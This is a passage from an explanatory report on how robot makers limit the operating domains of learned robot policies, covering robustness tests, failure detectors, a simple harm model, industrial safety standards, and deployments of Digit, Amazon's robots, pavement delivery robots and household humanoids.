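The position of objects is harder to control, and it mattered most in the largest of these tests on a real robot. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a version of π0 through 2,331 trials of three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the external camera's position and the table's height. Performance was most sensitive to the object's position, a little less to the camera's and least to the table's height. Object position ranked first even though the unfamiliar positions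 were about 6 inches from familiar ones, while the unfamiliar camera position was about 2.5 feet away. The policy had trained with two camera positions, which may have made it more tolerant of a third. The table height changed by only an inch, so the result is weak evidence about kitchens with much higher or lower worktops.

A much smaller test on a real robot supports the same conclusion. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to place one shuttlecock on top of another. It succeeded in 21 of 30 trials in familiar conditions, but in none of 10 when the object was in a new position and in 9 of 10 with other kinds of change. After further training, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with the object in a new position. Ten trials are too few for precise rates, since a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten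 about 6% of the time. The improvement still supports widening a domain in steps, with training for each new condition before the robot has to face it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran the broadest of these tests, with seven policies, 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths and 93,800 simulated runs. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Even the best, π0.5, a successor to π0, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%. The disturbances differed greatly in how much of a policy's normal success they left, on average:

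- 33% when something blocked part of the camera's view;
- 39% when the robot's estimate of its hand position was wrong;
- 48% when its movements came late;
- 78% when an irrelevant object was on the table.

A person leaning over the worktop can block the camera, so the people row matters for the robot's performance as well as for safety. If the policy runs on a distant computer, the domain also needs a limit on the data connection, because delay matters. With mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success, but with strong blur it kept only 0.5%, so the domain should specify how much blur is allowed.

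### When the instruction has no effect

Fei and colleagues were surprised at how little rewording the instructions affected most policies. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, it did about as well as before in one group of tasks. But when they changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero because the policies still tended to go for the original object. This matters for safety because the policies had learned which movement belonged to which scene, and the instruction made little difference.

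Morgan and colleagues found both patterns in 28 simulated tasks. A small policy called ACT performed almost as well with an instruction for a different task as with the right one. The two-armed version of π0.5 responded to language, but its success rate fell by 64% in relative terms when the researchers paraphrased the instruction. That version succeeded in only 12.6% of normal runs, so the drop was from a low baseline.

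The pattern in ACT is worse for a domain than failure on an unfamiliar phrase, which may just leave the robot doing nothing useful. If the robot does the wrong task, the tasks row is meaningless, because the software can approve an instruction that has no influence on what the robot does. w²VLA offers a partial remedy. A separate planner turns the instruction into a skill and an object, and only those reach the part that moves the arm. The maker could check that pair against the permitted list, which would be more reliable than checking free text, but would still have to test whether the arm does what the planner specified.

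To test how well their simulated results held outside simulation, Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their tasks on a real arm, using ACT. Simulation predicted absolute success rates only moderately well, explaining about half of the variation. It was better at predicting how much each change would hurt performance. When each result was divided by the success rate under normal conditions, the simulated and real figures differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. All of these tests use research versions of policies, often with little training for the task. A commercial robot may do better, but outsiders can't know unless its maker publishes similar tests.

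Such tests are slow on real hardware. Liao and colleagues needed about a minute per trial, or 13 hours per task, for only three conditions. A robot with 50 tasks would need about 650 hours, and might need them again after each retraining. Liao and colleagues used a statistical model to choose the most informative next trial, which typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. That helps with 50 tasks but isn't enough to cover 10,800.

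### Detecting failure while the robot works

If nobody can list every condition in which a policy fails, the robot might instead detect that it is failing. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector. The researchers ran a policy on many tasks, labelled each run as a success or a failure, and trained a small network to produce a failure score from the policy's internal signals. They kept some tasks out of training to test the detector on new ones.

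The detector raises an alarm at time t when the score rₜ exceeds a threshold δₜ, which changes as the task progresses. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, allowing a chosen share of them, α, to trigger a false alarm. With α at 0.1, a robot that completes 270 tasks successfully in a day would raise about 27 false alarms. A lower α means fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

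The method keeps false alarms near α only if the robot works in conditions like those of the earlier runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues therefore deliberately added runs with clutter, new backgrounds and reworded instructions. They compared their detector, SAFECAST, with SAFE and with a rule that calls every run a failure. The scores combine precision and recall, averaged over a range of values for α, and 1 is perfect:

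| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in every setting, but for π0 on a real arm the crude rule scored higher than both. The rule did well because more than half of the test runs failed, and it would be useless in practice because the robot could never finish a task. Still, a detector that scores below it is not ready for use in a kitchen. The real-robot samples were also small, with 76 runs to train the π0 detector and 72 to set its threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse under changes they didn't include, so the detector also has a limited operating domain.

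A more basic problem is that these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, while a safety engineer needs to know whether it will hurt someone. A robot that hits someone's elbow while loading the dishwasher still counts as successful if it puts every plate in. It can also fail harmlessly, for example by leaving a spoon on the table. To predict danger in a kitchen, a detector would need training on dangerous events, which are much rarer than failed tasks and which nobody wants to cause on purpose with people in the room.

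### A simple model of harm

Since makers can't yet rely on the policy or the detector, it helps to see what else a limit can change. A simple model multiplies five factors:

expected harm = robots × hours × hazardous events per hour × chance a person is in reach × severity

The hours are per robot, and severity is the average harm when a hazardous event happens with someone in reach. Each kind of limit acts on different factors:

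| Limit | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Place | Chance a person is in reach; hazardous events, if the room is simpler |
| Task | Hazardous events and severity |
| Access | Chance a person is in reach |
| Force and speed | Severity |
| Supervision | Hazardous events, if someone can intervene in time |
| Fleet size | Robots |

Take the office kitchen again, with a robot that may use knives and carry hot dishes. All the numbers here are invented. There are 200 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, and each has one hazardous event per 1,000 hours. A person is in reach 20% of the time, and 5% of the events with someone in reach cause a serious injury:

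| Version | Robots | Events per 1,000 hours | Person in reach | Serious injury if in reach | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 200 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Work mostly when the room is empty | 200 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| No knives or hot dishes | 200 | 0.5 | 20% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Both limits | 200 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Both limits, larger fleet | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% | 0.4 |

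Either limit alone cuts the harm by 90%, and both together cut it by 99%. Growing the fleet tenfold then cancels the benefit of one limit, even though each robot is as safe as before. To hold total harm steady as it grows, a company has to keep improving one of the other factors.

The factors are not independent, and assuming they are can make the result too optimistic. People walk over when a robot drops a glass, and they also bump cameras, block views and leave things in odd places. Suppose people are in reach only 20% of the time, but half of all hazardous events happen while they are there. The first version would then cause 10 serious injuries a year instead of 4. The limits can also work against each other, because a force limit that makes each injury milder may leave the robot with too little grip, so that it drops more plates and hazardous events become more common.

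The rate of hazardous events is the least certain number in the model, because it depends on how the policy behaves in conditions nobody has tested. A maker can more easily measure the chance that a person is in reach, by counting people in the room, and can reduce it by locking the door. Access is therefore the best limit to start with. It is also the limit customers will most want to remove, because a robot that works only in empty rooms can't do tasks that involve people, such as handing someone a cup.

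## Robots in warehouses, factories and public spaces

The owner of an industrial site can change the target operational domain to fit the robot's design domain. In a warehouse, for example, the owner can lock the doors, level the floor and move staff out of the robot's way, which Waymo cannot do on a freeway. Most robot safety standards are written on the assumption that the site has been adapted in this way.

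### Fences, scanners and zones

The oldest way to protect people from a robot is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. This works whatever the software does, because the fence keeps people out of reach. A laser scanner can replace the fence, slowing the robot when someone enters an outer zone and stopping it when they enter an inner one. Floor markings and training reduce the remaining risk. Each installation also needs its own risk assessment, because an arm that is harmless while stacking foam is dangerous while holding a blade.

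ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), usually called ISO 3691-4, applies this approach to driverless trucks, which carry loads around factories and warehouses. It defines these zones:

| Zone | Who can be there |
|---|---|
| Confined | Nobody; an enclosure keeps people out |
| Restricted | Only people the site has authorised and trained on the hazards |
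| Operating | People and trucks |
| Operating hazard | People and trucks, but with a specific danger, such as a low clearance or a place where trucks transfer loads |
| Public | Anyone, with no training or warning |

The standard doesn't cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones. It also defines the floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface, which rules out most pavements.

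TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) gives some of the limits from the previous edition. A truck could travel at its rated speed if it had more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead, and its system for detecting people was active. With detection muted, the limit fell to 0.3 metres per second and the site had to add floor markings or warnings. Road domains also have conditional limits, but a warehouse manager can often meet the clearance condition by moving shelves.

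The standard requires trucks to stop before their rigid parts touch a stationary person, but TÜV Rheinland notes that it doesn't cover people who walk up to a truck or step sideways into its path. Staff therefore need training not to step out in front of trucks.

The controls for braking and detecting people have to reach performance level d, a reliability class that allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. A fleet of 500 trucks running 20 hours a day works 3.65 million hours a year, so it could have up to about four such failures in that time. The class was designed for faults in the protective system and doesn't measure how often a fault-free neural network fails to recognise someone crouching behind a pallet. This omission matters little for a laser scanner, which reacts to almost anything in its field, but it could matter a lot for a robot that finds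 people with cameras.

### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, mostly arms. Part 1 deals with the robot itself and Part 2 with its installation, from design to disposal, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). The 2025 revision shifts the focus from the robot system to the "robot application", which ISO (2025) defines to include the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the 2011 edition only implied these elements.

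The change causes a problem for robots that run on a learned policy. A risk assessment covers a particular application, but a new instruction can change both the workpiece and the task within seconds. A maker who wants one assessment to cover many tasks must therefore limit the tasks and objects in advance.

Part 2 also takes in the rules for robots that share space with people, which ISO had published separately in 2016. One method, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard it can be. Another, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough away to stop before contact. In simplified form, the 2016 rules give the distance as:

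S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it takes to stop. B is the robot's braking distance, and C allows for outstretched arms and measurement errors.

A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.6 needs a separation of about 2 metres if C is 0.2 metres. If it takes 2 seconds to stop, because it has to reach a stable posture first, it needs 4.9 metres. Few warehouse aisles are that wide, so it would have to stop for almost everyone who walked past.

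Two-legged robots need to solve this problem, but no published ISO standard was written for them. When ISO considered a new standard for industrial robots that balance actively, the proposal explained that ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, leaves out industrial sites. The result is a draft called ISO 25785-1:

| Standard | Machines | Status |
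|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Second edition, June 2023 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Committee draft, still under review in September 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition; replacement in the approval phase in June 2026 |

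Nobody has to follow ISO 25785-1 yet, and its requirements could still change. After the committee's review, it goes to a vote of ISO's member countries, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part, which ISO will develop separately, will cover how to integrate these robots into a particular workplace. That part matters just as much, because most of the protection on an industrial site comes from the site itself.

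Most of this doesn't apply to a shop during opening hours. ANSI, the American standards body, says ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover service robots and household products that the public can access. For mobile robots outside industry, ISO points to ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the planned replacement for ISO 13482, which accounts for physical contact between robots and people.

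### Digit behind its barrier

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, shows how small a first industrial domain can be. The logistics company GXO tried it in late 2023 at a warehouse near Atlanta that serves the clothing brand Spanx, then signed a multi-year contract, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement*. At a factory run by Schaeffler, a car parts maker, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. The walk takes about a minute each way, assuming both directions take equally long. Digit works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. It works behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't detect people nearby.

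Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports the total for the GXO site, where the robot moves plastic bins called totes. At the Schaeffler pace of one load every two minutes, one robot would move 240 loads a day and reach 100,000 in 417 working days, while two could do it in less than a year. The total shows that the machine can repeat a task for a long time, but readers can't calculate its speed or reliability without knowing how many robots were used and how often people intervened.

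By September 2026, Digit robots were working at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If nobody was injured in that time, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the injury rate at 9.2 per 200,000 hours, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. American warehouses record roughly 5 injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, so even with no injuries, 65,000 hours would be too few to show that Digit injures people less often than warehouse work does.

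More seriously, the robots spent almost none of those hours with a person in reach. They were behind plexiglass, so a clean record mainly shows that the barrier protected people.

### Taking the barrier away

In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, which is designed to work without a barrier. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and it can walk around them, stop, or sit down if they come very close. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, and lights and sounds signal the robot's movements, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Sitting makes sense because the robot would fall over if it lost power. An earlier Digit had an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

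Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on safety measures outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a manager can stop a Digit with a handheld pendant, and that other systems can help the robot detect people its own sensors miss. The pendant helps only if somebody is watching. Even then, if that person takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. Sensors fixed to the building seem more useful because they can detect people around corners, where the robot's own sensors can't.

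Before Digit 5 works beside staff, Agility and its customers need evidence on at least these points:

- how often the robot misses people who are kneeling, partly hidden or carrying something large;
- how long it takes to sit down safely while holding a full load;
- what happens when it sits in an aisle that people need as an escape route.

Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told TecnoAndroid that the robot uses several kinds of vision-based sensor but wouldn't say which, so outsiders can't judge the first point from his answer.

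At 129 kilograms, the new robot is also about twice as heavy as the one at Schaeffler, and it can lift 50 pounds instead of 35. A heavier robot does more damage if it falls or walks into someone, so accidents could be more severe just as Agility lets people come within reach. Claims Journal also says that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels. A customer with flat floors and no stairs should therefore ask whether the job needs legs.

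Agility expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally by the end of that year. ISO 25785-1 may not be finished by then, and its part on integration almost certainly won't be, so the first customers will have to rely heavily on Agility's safety case and their own risk assessments. Agility has a strong reason to keep to its schedule. Verdict's *Agility Robotics to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI in $2.5bn deal* reports that the company has more than $300 million in orders for the new version, all dependent on contractual milestones.

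### Amazon's fleet and its robot arm

Amazon runs a much larger fleet by giving most of its robots a simpler job. In July 2025, the company announced that its fleet had reached one million robots across more than 300 sites. Many of these are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves across a fenced floor to workers standing at its edge. Workers who go inside the fence, perhaps to pick up a fallen item, wear a vest that the robots can detect, and nearby robots slow down or stop. Amazon built a different robot, Proteus, to move carts on floors where staff also work.

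A vest is a simple way to make people easier to detect. The robot only has to recognise a signal that the site requires them to carry, not every possible human shape. This works because Amazon decides who enters, whereas a city couldn't require everyone on a pavement to wear a vest.

Vulcan, an arm that Amazon introduced in 2025, has the harder task of putting items into crowded fabric shelves and taking them out. It uses cameras, force sensors and machine learning. Amazon tested it in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg, and said it could handle about three quarters of the types of item its warehouses stock. A person takes over when Vulcan can't move something.

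Vulcan's domain is limited mainly by which objects it can handle, and its fallback is to hand over to a human colleague. Both the limit and the fallback are easier to manage than on a road. If Vulcan drops a box of pencils, someone picks it up and Amazon can learn from the mistake. Amazon can therefore tolerate thousands of failures that injure nobody, whereas a robotaxi operator can't treat mistaken entries into construction zones as routine training examples. Amazon can also expand the domain one type of item at a time while people handle everything else.

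### What each kind of widening costs

An industrial robot's domain can grow in several directions, and a company that is ready for one of them may not be ready for another:

| Change | What is new | Evidence from Digit and Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Another site | Layout, floor, links to the site's other machines | Digit works at nine customer sites |
| More kinds of object | Weight, shape, fragility | Vulcan leaves about a quarter of item types to people |
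| Another task | Movements and ways to fail | Digit 4 mostly stacked bins; Agility designed Digit 5 to load machines and sort parts as well |
| No barrier | People within reach | Agility needed a new model, due about three years after Digit's first commercial contract |

Agility and Amazon don't publish the cost of each of these steps, and Agility's accounts don't separate them. Agility had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on revenue of about $1.8 million. Most of the loss was probably the cost of developing the technology.

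Longer working hours greatly reduce what a customer pays for each hour of a leased robot's work. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives the price of Digit 5 as about $200,000, or $8,500 a month on a long lease. The lease works out at $48 per hour of work if the robot runs eight hours a day for 22 days a month, and $14 if it runs 20 hours a day for 30 days, which Agility says the new battery allows.

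The floor space inside a robot's barrier costs relatively little. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those are feet, each robot takes up 200 square feet. At an assumed annual rent of $10 per square foot, that space costs $2,000 a year, about 2% of the lease.

The main drawback of the barrier is that it prevents robots from doing jobs that require sharing space with people. Velagapudi's examples include stacking goods on a pallet, pausing while a worker replaces the pallet, and walking along an aisle where people are working. Customers who only need a robot to follow a fixed route from a press to a conveyor have little reason to remove the plexiglass, which protects people better than any sensor.

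### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots began operating in public places without first spending years behind barriers. Starship, which makes small six-wheeled robots, said in October 2025 that it had completed more than 9 million deliveries with a fleet of over 2,700. Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats, grew to about 2,000 robots by the end of that year, and Coco had more than 1,000.

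The operational design domains of pavement delivery robots are like a robotaxi's, but smaller. The operator maps the kerbs, crossings and entrances in a service area and launches there before adding the next. People monitor the robots remotely and help when one gets stuck. Coco started with teleoperation, which got its robots onto real pavements early, and later automated more of the driving. But as with Tesla's supervised cars, the record from that early period measures the robot and the person together.

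These companies can start by operating among the public largely because their robots are light and slow. A loaded Starship robot weighs perhaps 45 kilograms and travels at about 6 kilometres an hour, which gives it around 60 joules of kinetic energy, slightly less than a 70-kilogram person walking at 5 kilometres an hour. The robot can still knock someone over, especially a child or an older person, but it is far less dangerous than a car.

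American states allow much heavier machines. Virginia's 2017 law set limits of 50 pounds and 10 miles per hour, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots of 550 pounds, not counting cargo, at 12 miles per hour on pavements. A robot at the Pennsylvania limits has almost 16 times the kinetic energy of one at the Virginia limits, so a good safety record for small robots wouldn't justify letting large ones use the same pavement.

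Stopping can cause a different kind of harm, even though being stationary would count as a safe state for most machines. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a wheelchair user was crossing a street when a Starship robot stopped on the ramp she needed to get back onto the pavement, leaving her in the road. The University of Pittsburgh paused the service.

American guidelines allow pedestrian routes as narrow as 48 inches (122 centimetres). A wheelchair needs about 76 centimetres and a Starship robot is about 55 centimetres wide, so the two can't pass each other on a route that narrow. A driverless truck as wide as the robot would need more than 155 centimetres between two walls to have the clearance that TÜV Rheinland describes. A pavement robot needs a fallback that clears the way, such as backing up to the last wide spot, and its operator should exclude routes without such spots.

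Pavement robots have also been involved in collisions. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve robot cutting in front of a man on a mobility scooter, who ran into it. In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks. Incidents like these become public mostly because somebody films them. No American authority publishes injury rates for pavement robots comparable to the crash data for robotaxis, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether incidents per delivery are falling.

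### Permits and bans

Cities can require businesses to get permission to run robots on pavements, and some have set tight limits. San Francisco decided in 2017 to allow only tests, with at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city. The robots had to stay in certain industrial areas and travel no faster than 3 miles per hour, with a person nearby. Toronto banned the robots from pavements in 2021, after disability advocates objected. Chicago residents started a petition in late 2025 to pause the city's pilot programme.

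Capping the number of robots is useful when they are new, because it limits total harm while the city learns how often they block ramps or hit people. But San Francisco's cap of nine robots was so low that the city would have gathered hardly any evidence. Nine robots each making ten trips a day would complete about 33,000 trips a year. If wheelchair users had trouble on one trip in 10,000, the city would expect about three cases a year, too few to compare companies or neighbourhoods.

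A better permit would let the fleet grow when the operator shows good results. The city could ask for the number of blocked ramps, falls, collisions and remote interventions per thousand trips on each street, and remove streets with bad figures from the permit. It could also require a phone number on each robot and a time limit for moving stuck robots. Such a permit would give local officials the influence over particular streets that San Diego's transit agency wanted for robotaxis.

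Permits don't settle whether pedestrians should have to share the pavement with robots. A warehouse worker gets training, has a supervisor to complain to and is usually covered by the employer's insurance if a robot injures them. Someone walking to a bus stop has none of these protections and gains nothing from someone else's delivery. A pavement robot should therefore have to be safe around people who do nothing to accommodate it, including a toddler who runs up to it and a blind person who doesn't know it's there.

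### Shops

Shoppers haven't agreed to learn how a shop's robots work, and some of them are young children, who wouldn't be on an industrial site. In 2016, a security robot weighing about 300 pounds knocked over a 16-month-old child at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California.

A shop, unlike a pavement, can close to the public. A cleaning or stocking robot that works only at night, with trained staff, is in something close to a restricted zone, even though the same floor is a public zone at noon. Because the doors are locked during those hours, the owner doesn't have to rely on the robot to recognise a child. The robot's record at night shouldn't count as evidence for daytime work, just as Digit's hours behind plexiglass don't show how it behaves among people.

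### Does success on an engineered site carry over?

Diez told Claims Journal that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Starting in industry makes sense because industrial customers can pay for an expensive machine, prepare the floor and keep people away while the robot is still unreliable. The makers learn how long motors last, how often grippers slip and how to repair robots quickly, all of which is useful elsewhere. They also earn money before they solve the hardest problems, although, judging by its accounts, Agility hasn't earned much yet.

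Critics can answer that engineered sites remove the difficulties that matter in open ones. A robot that has moved a million identical bins across a flat floor has not encountered dogs, prams or broken paving, and more hours of the same work won't change that. The three best ways of protecting people on engineered sites are keeping them out, training them and making them wear a vest, and none of these works on a street.

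Starship also shows that a company can deploy robots in public spaces without starting in factories. It limited its robots' weight and speed instead of people's access. This approach wouldn't work for a 129-kilogram robot that lifts heavy boxes, because customers buy it for its size and strength. Heavy robots should therefore start on engineered sites, but their makers shouldn't present operating hours there as evidence that the robots are safe among the public.

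A manufacturer can make the industrial record more useful by separately counting the hours when someone is within reach. Suppose 100 robots without barriers each work 5,000 hours a year, with a trained worker within reach 2% of the time. Of the 500,000 total hours, only 10,000 would be relevant to working beside people. If nobody were hurt in those hours, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 3 injuries per 10,000 hours near staff. The manufacturer could use that record to decide whether to let in untrained employees, and then escorted visitors, but the record would still include no hours near unsupervised children.

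## Robots in homes

People can't adapt a home to a robot as thoroughly as they can a warehouse. Parents can lock a door, but they can't train a toddler to keep clear of a moving arm. Even so, companies are taking orders for general-purpose household robots. So far, to limit these robots, they rely mainly on a short list of tasks and a remote operator who takes over when the robot can't manage.

### Orders, deliveries and tests

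The robot closest to ordinary customers is NEO, a two-legged humanoid from the American company 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X (2026) claims that it sold its entire first year of production, over 10,000 robots, within five days of opening orders in October 2025. But an order is a weak commitment. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a refundable deposit of $200 towards a price of $20,000, or a subscription at $499 a month. Deposits on 10,000 orders would total $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer bought the robot outright.

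Deliveries are harder to confirm. In April 2026, 1X was sending the robots from its Californian factory to its own laboratory and to internal home tests. In October, its order page still listed 2026 as the start of American deliveries. Late that month, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. There seems to be no reliable public count of NEOs in customers' homes, or any public figure for the share of their work that operators do.

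1X intends NEO to work by itself most of the time, folding laundry, tidying shelves and cleaning up. The first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks alone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, and 1X blocks cooking completely at first. In an early press test, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person in a headset controlled all of these movements, so the test did not show what the robot could do by itself. 1X has since given NEO hands with touch sensors, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

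Figure, a Californian competitor, has published better evidence of autonomy but is further from selling a household robot. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* calls Figure's latest system a research milestone, not a product on sale.

### Homes, rooms, tasks and hours

Waymo maps a city once and can then carry thousands of riders on the same streets, but a household robot company has to repeat the setup in every home. If each setup took a technician two hours, 10,000 homes would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. The setup also goes out of date when a baby learns to crawl or a visitor brings a dog, and nobody tells the company about these changes.

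A company can't collect much evidence in each home before the robot starts work there, either. By the 3/n rule, a robot would have to complete 300 chores without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 100. At ten chores a day, that would take a month per home. The company therefore has to rely on tests in other homes, but a robot that does well on average can still do badly in a few homes.

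A company can expand in at least four ways:

| What grows | What is new | What can enforce the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Layout, belongings, children, pets, stairs | Questions before delivery | Households change, and visitors arrive |
| Rooms | Water in bathrooms, heat and blades in kitchens | No-go areas on the robot's map | People carry objects between rooms |
| Tasks | Movements, tools, ways to cause harm | A list of blocked tasks | The robot may not do the task it was given |
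| Hours without supervision | Nobody to stop a mistake | A schedule, with an operator on duty | Watching for rare mistakes is dull work |

The company can best decide task by task what the robot may do. It can test towel folding in many homes before releasing it, and withdraw that task from the whole fleet with one update. Owners are better placed to choose rooms, because they know things like which room has a baby's cot. The company could also start with households that have no stairs or small children, and end supervision separately for each task. For example, an operator might watch the robot load the dishwasher but let it fold towels unsupervised.

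A robot that works while everyone is out has no people within reach, which makes those hours attractive under the simple model of harm for the office kitchen. But nobody is home to turn off a tap the robot left running or to smell smoke, so folding towels is a much better task for those hours than ironing.

### Training in about 100 homes

*π0.5* (2025), a study by Black, Brown and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, shows the value of adding homes most clearly. It tested whether a learned policy could tidy homes that were absent from its training data. The researchers used wheeled robots with two arms and recorded about 400 hours of household work in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots or images and text from the web.

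The policy, also called π0.5, turns an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" into a smaller task in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements for that task. Simple motor controllers carry out the movements without separate collision detection, so nothing outside the network checks whether an arm is about to hit someone. That may be acceptable in a supervised experiment.

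Black and colleagues tested the policy in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. The score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The researchers report that the policy succeeded consistently in each home.

To measure the effect of adding homes, Black and colleagues trained versions of their model with data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Each version saw the same number of different examples, so any improvement came from more varied places, not from more data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well on average as one trained on data from the test rooms.

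However, this worked only in combination with the other training material. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives these success rates for moving kinds of object that were missing from the robot data:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 94% |
| Without web data | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 49% |
| Without data from arms fixed in place in other homes | 31% |

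The fixed arms were lighter and easier to transport than the wheeled robots, so the researchers could take them to a wider range of homes. Leaving out the data from these arms reduced performance the most, which is strong evidence that data from varied homes matters, even when a different type of robot collects it.

Matching a version trained on the test rooms is still a modest standard, because that version makes mistakes too. π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

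Handles also caused trouble in another test. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports tests of a door-opening policy on three real doors. The policy often failed to grasp two of the handles, which were on the right side of the door. Right-side handles were rare in the training data. Someone writing a domain for a household robot would probably list stairs and lighting, but might not think to include which side a door's handle is on.

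### Figure's test in 30 homes

The strongest later result with published numbers comes from Figure. In September 2026, it tested its humanoid robot, running a policy called Helix 2.5, on three chores in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure rented the homes and collected no data in them beforehand. The policy had trained on the same chores in other places, with different toys, towels and bedding. Figure's previous policy had needed data from the places where the robot would later work.

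Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the conditions for success:

- **Living room:** put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold each one with its four corners within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes.
- **Bed:** bring the pillows and both duvet corners into the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth, taking at most a minute per pillow and per side.

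Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the policy completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An attempt counted as a failure if the chore was only partly finished or a person stepped in for safety. A version without prior training on Figure's collection of human behaviour completed 8.3% in his account and 9% in most others.

This scoring is much harsher than the one for π0.5. If a robot has a 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys, and the chances are independent, it will finish the room 56% of the time. At 83% per toy, π0.5's success rate with familiar kinds of object, it would finish only 7% of the time. Figure's 56% may therefore be the better performance, although the two tests are too different for a proper comparison.

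For a customer, the number of homes is more informative than the number of attempts. The robot made an average of 14 attempts per home. Its 56% success rate could mean that it had about the same chance everywhere, or that it always worked in 17 homes and never in the other 13. A company planning to widen its domain by household would need to know which is true. The homes were rented, so probably no family was living in them during the tests.

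Like the failure detectors, this test measured whether the robot finished its task, not how dangerous it was. Figure reported the results itself, without peer review.

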